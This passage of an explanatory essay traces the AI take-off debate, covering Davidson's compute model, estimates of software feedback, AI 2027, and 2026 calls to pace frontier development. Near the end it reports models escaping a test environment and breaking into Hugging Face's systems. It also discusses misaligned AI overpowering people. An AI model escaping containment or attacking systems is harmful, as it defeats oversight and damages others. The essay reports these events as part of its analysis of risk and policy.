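The concession is also narrow. Yudkowsky added that he had not been talking about the space above human intelligence, which he still considers vast. He did not say that AI would cross that space slowly, or that its makers would survive. His confident predictions were about what happens after AI has far surpassed human intelligence, so the concession does not contradict them. Another participant pointed out that the old arguments about take-off mostly concerned AI far more advanced than anything that existed in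 2025.

Yudkowsky may also have changed his mind about how AI would work. The person who debated Kokotajlo said that Yudkowsky stopped writing about the deep mathematics of intelligence some time after 2011, and that by about 2016 he was talking about huge matrices of numbers that nobody understands. But this person had found no place where Yudkowsky withdrew his earlier writings on take-off, and assumed that he still stood by them because he had disowned other old essays.

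The individual statements and the 69% in the 2020 survey show that some experienced people changed their views, but not that most founders came to expect a gradual take-off. Because turnover was high, newcomers and a broader definition of who belongs to the community likely account for a large part of any shift since 2014, although nobody has the data to say how large.

### The same conclusion for new reasons

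Ngo also noticed that safety researchers had replaced or added to many of their original arguments but still concluded that AI was extremely dangerous. He wrote that keeping a conclusion while changing the reasons for it is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", especially when the conclusion is important to one's friends and colleagues. People who reason this way would have found some argument for AI risk whatever the evidence showed about take-off.

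Wei Dai thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others who had been involved from the start, because many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that people had not written up clearly or emphasised. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed early on that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, which shows that he already worried about flaws in human judgement. Dai also recalled that he and others had wanted a single AI to end up in charge both because they thought a local intelligence explosion was likely and because they feared that competition among many AI systems would lead to a bad outcome anyway. Doubts about a sudden jump would therefore have removed only part of their reason for concern.

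Ngo apologised and said he had meant to evaluate the field as a whole, not its founders. He still thought that newcomers' disagreements and founders' changes of mind were weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Dai answered that even a very important field would have some of both, so they should count against it only if they were more common than expected. Ngo replied that he had found more of them than he expected. His opinion of the original arguments had gone from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", and Dai said this made sense.

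When a field replaces its main arguments, that is only weak evidence that its conclusions are wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers replace their main arguments within ten years in half of the fields whose conclusions are right and in three-quarters of the fields whose conclusions are wrong. Someone who gave a field even odds of being right should lower that estimate to 40% after learning that it had replaced its arguments. A single good argument or experiment could easily outweigh that change. Someone who already knew about the replacement when they made their estimate has no reason to lower it again.

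The conclusion may also have survived for a less suspicious reason. People who come to doubt a sudden jump and therefore decide that AI is safe will probably leave the AI safety community, while those who doubt the jump but worry about misuse or a gradual loss of control will stay. After enough years, nearly everyone who remains will believe that AI is dangerous, for various reasons, even if each of them has reasoned honestly. This also makes the community's agreement weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because people who disagreed have left or never joined.

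One way to tell honest revision from rationalisation is to see whether people's plans changed along with their reasons. Some researchers' plans did change. MIRI's staff had privately discussed pivotal acts to stop other AI projects. In 2022, most of the comments from DeepMind's alignment team rejected or disliked the idea that such an act was necessary, and several members preferred cooperation between AI companies or limited systems that help people coordinate. The team also planned to improve the monitoring of AI capabilities, which is much more useful if dangerous abilities develop over months or years than if they appear overnight.

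## A fast ending after a gradual run-up

Many safety researchers now think AI will improve without any large break in the trend, but will still go from doing a substantial share of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it in only a few years, or even months. Christiano had already suggested that AI research might double in speed at shorter and shorter intervals. By 2023 there was a detailed model of how that could happen.

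### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built the model by extending Cotra's forecast and explained its main results in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He measured AI systems by the "effective compute" used to train them, the amount of calculation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same ability with half the calculation, effective compute doubles on the same chips. Davidson assumed that ability rises continuously with effective compute.

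In Cotra's forecast, chips and algorithms improved at steady rates. In Davidson's, they improve faster when more research goes into them, and AI does a growing share of that research. The feedback loop has four steps:

1. Companies spend more on training runs and on research into chips and algorithms.
2. Effective compute grows, so they can train more capable AI.
3. The new AI can do more of the world's cognitive tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms.
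4. Research speeds up, and the money to be made from AI attracts more spending.

Davidson measured take-off from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it can do all of them. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. It counts AI as able to do a task if handing the task over would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering. He was therefore measuring what AI could do, whether or not companies had started using it.

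Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do everything would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of it. He was very unsure of this number and thought anything from ten to a billion times was possible. With a 10,000-fold gap, take-off would last nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold, and he estimated that take-off would last about three years, which implies growth of about 22-fold a year. He also estimated that superintelligence would probably follow less than a year after AGI.

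Progress is continuous throughout this calculation. Even so, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that take-off would last less than a year, and about a 60% chance that it would last less than five years.

One reason to expect such rapid growth was that investment could rise sharply. When he wrote, the world spent about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of the total pay of the world's workers at the time. Investors who saw that coming would have good reason to spend far more. In the shortest take-offs, much of the growth would come from using a larger share of the world's existing chips for a single training run, which is a version of Bostrom's hardware overhang.

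Davidson also drew a new argument from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. By his figures, the human brain is three times larger, but humans have at most twice as long to learn. Developers who triple a model's size usually triple its training data too. This might therefore improve a model by more than the step from chimpanzee to human.

Davidson's main reason for thinking take-off might last longer than five years was that AI's abilities are so uneven. Computers never sleep, remember enormous amounts, and learn best where there is plenty of data and answers are easy to check. These advantages might let them do a fifth of all tasks long before they could do the rest. Davidson noted that the chimpanzee comparison leaves out this possibility, because it puts intelligence on a single scale.

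### How much the model can tell us

All these numbers are educated guesses. Davidson wrote that his probabilities were still changing and that he would probably find them unreasonable in hindsight. His guess about when investors would "wake up" to AI already looks wrong. He assumed they would do so around 2034 and then spend at something like a wartime rate. Their spending has not quite reached that rate, but the capital spending planned for 2026 suggests that they woke up years earlier than he expected.

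The result also depends on how hard AGI is to build. Davidson's middle estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ operations, and he found that take-off became significantly faster if it took only 10³¹. If AGI is fairly easy to build, the gap between it and a system that does 20% of tasks can't be enormous. By this reasoning, people who expect AGI soon should also expect a short take-off.

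Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where anyone can change the model's assumptions. Most changes move the date of AGI without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappears if adding researchers hardly speeds up the work, or if the few tasks AI can't do hold up all the others. Economists have studied both problems in ordinary industries, but not in one that had added 100 million artificial researchers.

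Davidson expected AI's economic effects to take longer than the growth in its abilities. He thought that if AI does what its makers intend, it would take about ten years to go from doing 20% of economic tasks in practice to more than 95%. Production also needs physical inputs, so in his model an unlimited supply of thinking would raise world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stayed the same.

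If AI systems don't do what their makers intend, the order could be reversed. Human decisions would limit the systems' influence until the systems worked out that together they could overpower people, and then their influence could grow suddenly. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first became able to overpower people. Most such cases would count as fast take-offs under Christiano's revenue test.

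Davidson agreed with Christiano that progress would probably be continuous, but was less sure that take-off would be slow by Christiano's test, which used the doubling times of world output. In 2017 Christiano had expected each doubling to take about half as long as the one before. Davidson's best guess was that a couple of doublings would take only a third or a quarter as long, and he thought there was more than a 20% chance that one would take less than an eighth as long. None of the five doublings between 1913 and 2019 took less than half as long as the one before.

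### Why "slow take-off" became a misleading name

Davidson forecast a take-off lasting only about three years. People who followed the debate would have called it slow, but Davidson preferred to give the number of years.

The LessWrong user Raemon made the fullest complaint about the name in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024). For a long time he had assumed that a slow take-off was one that took longer. He blamed Christiano's influence, since Christiano expected both smoother progress and a later arrival of powerful AI, and readers merged the two ideas. Raemon thought a smooth take-off could easily finish earlier than a sudden one, because AI would help to build better AI for years instead of contributing almost nothing until near the end.

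Christiano had said this openly in his 2018 essay, under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". In 2021 Yudkowsky called that wording disingenuous, because people who expected a slow take-off usually thought AI's large effects were further away. Both had a point, because Christiano was comparing two possible futures in which AGI was equally hard to build, while Yudkowsky was comparing what people on the two sides predicted.

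Davidson's model quantifies Christiano's comparison. If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, shortening take-off by two years delays its end by three years. A five-year take-off from 2035 to 2040 would become a three-year take-off from 2040 to 2043. With the faster take-off, fully capable AI arrives later, but people have less time to prepare once AI becomes obviously important.

Raemon worried that policymakers who heard about a "slow" take-off would think they had decades. He wanted people to say "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One reply was that these words leave out the most important quantity, the time between the first AI that could transform the world and AI far beyond human ability. Suppose the first takes 3 × 10³³ operations to train and the second takes 10³⁴. Developers might cover that difference in a year just by making their training runs larger, so progress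 would be smooth and take-off very short, whether it happened in 2028 or in 2060.

Another commenter suggested naming the unit of time, as in "a months-long take-off". This is the clearest proposal and is close to what Bostrom did in 2014. On Bostrom's scale, Davidson's three years would be moderate. The shift in what these terms mean also makes the change in opinion look larger than it was, because someone who moved from "fast" to "slow" after 2018 may have gone from expecting a take-off of a few months to one of a few years.

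### Software that improves software

The quickest part of Davidson's loop begins once AI can do AI research. AI can then improve its own software without new factories or more chips.

Davidson used a rough calculation to show why this might be quick. If 20,000 good researchers now need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, a doubling takes 40,000 years of work. The easy discoveries will be gone by the time AGI exists, so a doubling might then take 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that had just trained an AGI could use a tenth of the same chips to run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a person. Those copies would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks, though Davidson's own rough figure for the doubling was a month.

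The next doubling could be slower or faster, depending on which of two effects is stronger. The best remaining ideas are harder to find, but better software lets the same chips do more research.

Researchers use the letter r for the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort doubles quality twice. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

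1. To double software quality, the total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the last.
2. If AI does all the research and the amount it does grows in proportion to software quality, work proceeds twice as fast after each doubling.
3. Dividing the first factor by the second gives the change in time:

length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

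If r is greater than 1, the result is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. The totals below assume that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

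With r = 2, software would double infinitely many times in less than 21 months, so one of the assumptions would have to fail before then. With r = 0.7, software still improves, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last. A fairly small difference in r therefore determines whether there is an intelligence explosion or a long slowdown.

The assumptions are strong. AI has to do all the research, since otherwise human researchers would slow it down. Doubling software quality has to double the amount of useful research, but a million extra researchers may duplicate one another's work, and some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is. And r has to stay constant, which it can't do forever, because there must be a limit to how much software can get out of a chip.

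### Estimating r

Davidson later joined Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In a 2025 paper there, he and Tom Houlden estimated that r was between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and assumed that it would fall as software approached its limits. They thought there was about a 60% chance that AI doing its own research would produce more than three years of ordinary AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years' progress in that time.

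Others who have tried to measure r also find values on both sides of 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* compares estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability for r is above 1, but the estimates are very uncertain because nobody has good measures of how much research went into AI software or how much that software improved.

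*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that illustrates the difficulty. If research effort and software efficiency have both been growing steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- or threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so suppose that effort triples each year. Excluding small models, the estimates of efficiency growth that the paper collects range from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training the largest models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. The first figure gives an r of 0.8 and the second gives 2.1.

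These figures also come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as people. If the extra chips caused much of the progress, artificial researchers working with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the figures suggest. The most common objection to a fast software loop is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and they count the other 90% as experiments.

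Suppose, for example, that a research project takes ten weeks, four for thinking and writing code and six for running experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times as fast, the project still takes just over six weeks, so research is only about 1.7 times as fast.

The formula can include this limit. Let a be the number of times that useful research doubles when software quality doubles. In the simple model a is 1, but a shortage of chips for experiments would make it smaller. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r × a is greater than 1. With r = 2 and a = 0.5, each doubling takes the same time as the last.

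People who expect a fast software loop reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also plan each test more carefully than people do, and try most ideas on small models first. Small models may be a poor guide to large ones, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms have improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, which suggests that some of the best ideas help only at a scale few experiments can reach. Researchers have used changes in the relative prices of staff and chips to try to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

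### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known description of a fast ending is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In it, by March 2027 an American company has an AI that writes code better than its best engineers. The company uses many copies of this AI to speed up its research, then uses each better system to build the next, and has a superintelligence by the end of the year. This final stage takes about nine months and follows several years in which AI assistants become steadily more useful and profitable.

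The scenario's ending is fast, as Yudkowsky expected, but almost everything before it resembles what Christiano expected. The company is large and famous, it has close rivals, and governments are paying attention. It is only a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, but that lead is decisive because each month brings more progress than the last.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction. The authors said that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their earlier one, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In *Q1 2026 timelines update*, published in April, Kokotajlo wrote that the group was tentatively planning to revise its forecasts every quarter. At the time, the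 group thought METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, faster than the long-run average, which brings the forecast dates forward again.

A change in the date need not affect the length of take-off. The fast stage could last nine months whether it begins in 2027 or 2032. But the reason given for the December revision matters for the run-up. If AI helps less with research before it can do all the coding, research speeds up less beforehand and people get less warning.

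### Cotra's range of views

Cotra described a wider range of expectations in 2026. She asked readers to suppose that AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028, and then to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft would make each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI improves its own software for some months and becomes unimaginably more capable than people while physical technology hardly changes. It then produces in weeks or months what would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve that quickly until machines also make the chips, build the factories and supply the power. People would see robots and new industries before AI could do all of science, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra thought most people who weren't worried about AI catastrophe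 held a third view, in which automated science is useful but speeds up progress only modestly, or just stops it from slowing down.

*AI 2027* fits the fast view, and Davidson's central estimate falls between the fast and slow views. Both would have counted as extreme in most discussions outside the AI safety community. Ajeya Cotra said in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (*Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*) that there was a pretty good chance the world of 2050 would differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

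She also suspected that people now disagree less about when AGI will arrive than about what will happen next. This is partly because definitions have changed. Those who expect AGI within a year or two often have a less powerful system in mind, so they have to allow more time between it and superintelligence. The disagreement still matters for the old question of whether one project could control the world. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, a project might not need to be far ahead in AI to take control.

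### What AI companies have measured

Until recently this debate was about models and scenarios. AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much research AI does, and the first results are mixed.

In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a very fast rise in the kind of work that Davidson and Kokotajlo expect to produce a fast ending. But people supervised Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of each piece of work Claude had led. The figure also covers only one company, which has a commercial interest in showing that its product can do valuable work.

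In the same month, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that the index measures shares of researchers' time and that the work Claude leads takes up no human time. Researchers would still have to do the other 74%, so research would be at most about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to make the remaining work go about one and a half times as fast. Even an excellent assistant may not achieve this if most of that work is waiting for experiments to finish.

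As AI takes over more of the work, each further step speeds up research more. By the same arithmetic, research would be twice as fast when AI led 50% of it, and ten times as fast when AI led 90%. If AI does the last tenth badly, the speed-up stops at tenfold. Davidson's point about uneven abilities therefore applies to a research laboratory too, and a rising index doesn't measure how hard the last part will be.

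Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the whole feedback loop is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps accelerating its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside resources. They calculated that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they put the actual gain at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test programs with little supervision.

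If the gains compound and the leading score keeps rising by about 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, and a 15% gain about seven times. So the loop could already be very powerful and still fall short of the threshold. AI progress can also accelerate below the threshold as long as companies keep adding chips and people, which revenue from AI products helps to pay for.

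Cunningham and colleagues describe their estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and more productive engineers don't always make research more productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop has been getting stronger, and don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining.

It might also do so only for a while. Improving AI partly involves making kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips, more efficient. AI is good at this because anyone can quickly check whether the new program is faster. But if a kernel already uses half of what the chip can do, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. Progress might surge while AI exhausts such improvements, then slow until AI learns to do the parts of research that are harder to check.

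AI could also become excellent at AI research without improving nearly as much at other things, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. There are already signs that progress is uneven in this way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI will be able to complete software engineering tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It also raises the chance of AI doing all AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, a large change for someone who follows the subject closely.

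It may be hard to recognise the start of a self-sustaining loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI research, like the multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. It measures how much each improvement helps with the next, relative to how quickly further improvements get harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. This can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate, because the first few cycles add little. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, if spending on chips is driving it.

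Trends in test scores therefore can't settle the matter. Researchers need to know what caused the improvement, and much of that information is inside a few companies. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much computing power any AI company uses to run AI systems that do its research.

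## Whether heavy early investment makes take-off safer

The companies that now use AI to speed up their own research reached this stage by spending heavily on chips. OpenAI's leaders had a safety argument for moving quickly. In 2023, *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, because people could get used to weaker systems, adapt the economy and pass laws while the stakes were fairly low. The company therefore planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from how people used them.

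*Planning for AGI and beyond* also reported that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. By take-off they meant the step from the first AGI to more powerful successors, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They expected an early AGI to make it easier for developers to coordinate and to leave a smaller overhang of unused hardware or spending capacity.

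Two people outside the company wrote the strongest version of this case they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), though neither fully accepted it. It has four premises:

1. A slow, continuous take-off is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow take-off is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during take-off is worth more than time before it.
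4. People can get through an early, slow take-off safely.

The two writers conceded that a slow take-off many years from now would be safer still, because people would have just as much time during take-off and more time to prepare beforehand. The case for hurrying therefore depends on the second premise, that waiting makes a slow take-off less likely.

They supported the first premise mainly by arguing that safety work has to keep up with capability. If AI improves continuously, developers can use each generation to help make the next one safe. After a sudden jump in capability, methods that worked on the last system might fail on the new one. But a gradual take-off gives more companies and governments time to build powerful AI. One reader also doubted that society could adapt even to a slow take-off.

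### Unused money and unused chips

An invented example shows why an overhang might matter. A laboratory that has never spent more than $10 million on a training run finds a method that seems to lead to AGI, and investors offer it $10 billion. At constant prices it can now buy 1,000 times as much compute, or about ten doublings. A laboratory that was already spending $5 billion would get only one doubling from the same offer.

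Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every six months. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take about five years. Davidson estimated that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI able to do all of them are four factors of ten apart in compute. A thousandfold increase would cover three of those four, so the first laboratory could go through most of take-off in a single training run.

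However, a sudden order for a thousand times as many chips would raise their price, and if the chips did not exist yet, manufacturers might need years to produce them. Chips that somebody already owns can therefore produce sudden progress faster than unspent money can, and heavy investment turns that money into chips.

Most of the chips that AI companies have bought are not training their largest models. Suppose a company owns $100 billion worth of AI chips that last four years. Using all of them for three months would cost about $6 billion, roughly 12 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4 in 2025. That is an increase of between three and four doublings without buying more chips. The real figure may be lower, because newer training runs probably cost more than Grok 4's and the company would have to stop serving its customers to use them all. Early investment has probably made the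 largest possible jump smaller, but it has not removed the overhang.

Investment also increases the supply of chips, because chip orders pay for new factories. When Altman tried to raise money for new chip factories in early 2024, critics said he was undercutting OpenAI's own safety strategy. The stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If it would have grown only 1.5-fold a year without the rush into AI, then after three years the stock is more than ten times as large as it would otherwise have been.

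Those extra chips matter most if somebody discovers a much better algorithm. A company that already uses all its hardware has no overhang with its current methods. But if a new method needs only a thirtieth of the compute, the same chips can suddenly do 30 times as much useful training, or almost five doublings. The company with the most chips gains the most. Early spending therefore offers little protection against the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, and could make its effects larger.

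### Whether an early start helps developers coordinate

The second premise depends on more than hardware. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. They also needed so many chips that outsiders could see what they were doing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggested that agreement would become harder as profits grew and more developers caught up.

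But hurrying helps to produce those profits and competitors. A successful product shows investors that AI is worth funding and shows rivals what is possible. Amodei, whose company was itself a breakaway from OpenAI, acknowledged part of this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a leading company can do more to get others to adopt better safety practices, but he wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

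By 2026 the field was still concentrated. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought two American companies dominated it and that others would struggle to catch up. This is roughly what supporters of the 2023 argument hoped for. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that Chinese models are rarely more than a year behind them. A company with such a short lead can't stop for long without losing it, unless the others stop too.

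### What the time is worth

If an earlier start does make take-off longer, it also leaves less time before take-off. In the example from Davidson's model, a five-year take-off starts in 2035 and a three-year one starts in 2040. The earlier start gives people two more years during take-off but five fewer years before it, so it is better only if a year during take-off is worth at least two and a half times as much as a year before. Davidson was comparing different assumptions about the technology, so his example does not show that a company could bring about an earlier, longer take-off by spending more.

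There are good reasons to value the later years more. Safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems, governments tend to regulate technologies that already exist, and people can learn to live with AI by using it. OpenAI said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. One reader of the 2023 post thought alignment research had made almost no progress before GPT-3.5, and guessed that time during take-off was worth ten times as much to the field as time before it.

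The ratio depends on what kind of safety work people need. Steinhardt thought in 2013 that developers could add safety methods late, which would make experiments on nearly finished systems especially valuable. Yudkowsky thought a safe AI needs a different design from the beginning, in which case the early years may be worth more. Some work, such as training new researchers or negotiating a treaty, takes a long time however good the available models are.

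Defenders of an early start expect AI to do much of the later safety research itself. They argue that checking this research is easier than doing it, and that systems useful enough to help need not be dangerous. Another reader doubted that people could still check the work once AI was more capable than they were. That problem would be worst late in take-off, when the defenders expect to get the most from their extra time.

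A more basic objection was that companies can't choose a slow take-off, because the speed of take-off depends mostly on the technology. Someone replied by comparing the odds of survival in two imagined worlds. In one, alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast take-off, so the chance of survival is 1% if companies hold back and zero if they hurry. In the other, overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the assumed rise from 5% to 50%, which opponents of hurrying would dispute.

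### Whether a pause would create an overhang

The same argument counts against pausing. If governments banned larger training runs but chips kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when the ban ended. One commenter guessed that hardware and algorithms contribute about equally to progress. If so, during a six-month pause that stopped work on algorithms, hardware would still improve enough to allow three months' worth of progress, which developers would make soon after the pause ended. People would gain six months with current AI and lose three months with more powerful AI.

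That is a good trade unless the later months are worth more than twice as much as the earlier ones. But if later months are worth more, a pause during take-off is more attractive than one beforehand, because it adds the more valuable months. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

Supporters of a pause can also try to prevent the overhang. One reader thought chips would be easier to control than software, because making them depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow everyone down. A long ban on larger training runs would presumably also discourage companies from buying chips, just as the rush to train larger models has encouraged them to buy more. And regulators could let training runs grow slowly after a pause instead of removing every limit at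 once. OpenAI itself had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grew.

The length of the pause also limits the size of the jump. If training compute would otherwise have doubled every six months, a one-year pause could lead to at most a fourfold jump. A ten-year pause could lead to a much larger one if chip production continued throughout.

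### The laboratories turn towards slowing down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. The next week, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

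The employees wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei signed the letter, as did Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, according to Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

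Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up AI research and the Hugging Face attack showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries coordinate with government support, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

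Amodei did not think he should have called for a slowdown earlier. The 2023 proposals "made little sense" to him because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is close to the 2023 argument that time during take-off is worth more, though he used it to support a slowdown.

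Scott Alexander had been suspicious of such plans from the start. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he imagined an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began to hold back some of their work, which made it easier to judge whether they would keep their version of this promise.

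| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | A model had escaped its test environment |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next leading model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |
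| Anthropic, November | General release of new leading models | Until it can detect misuse better | To prevent misuse |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources to safety work during its August pause. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. Its September pause ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training.

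These pauses were too short to create much of an overhang. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 4% in 11 days and 17% in six weeks. The pauses also gave alignment researchers very little time, although the flaws OpenAI found show that even 11 days can be useful for practical security work.

### Opposition to the slowdown

Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for Amodei's proposal within days, but the two governments that mattered most, those of the US and China, were hostile. Alberto reported that Donald Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to restrain China's AI industry and preserve American dominance. The two governments later agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than an agreement about the pace of AI development.

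Musk's support was limited too. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. By the 2023 argument, this could make things worse, because if companies keep improving AI privately, the public and lawmakers will face a larger jump when one of them releases it. Anthropic's pause on general releases carries some of the same risk, though it could also stop criminals from using the models.

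Other critics feared regulation more than delay. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also thought that rules requiring large legal teams would protect existing laboratories from newcomers. That is a real drawback, although in the 2023 argument having few developers was an advantage.

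### Since October

Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November. Anthropic announced the delay to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained leading model for research on more capable AI. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

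The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic had used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It also reported METR's finding, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Anthropic had said in September that it could find no sustained doubling of this kind.

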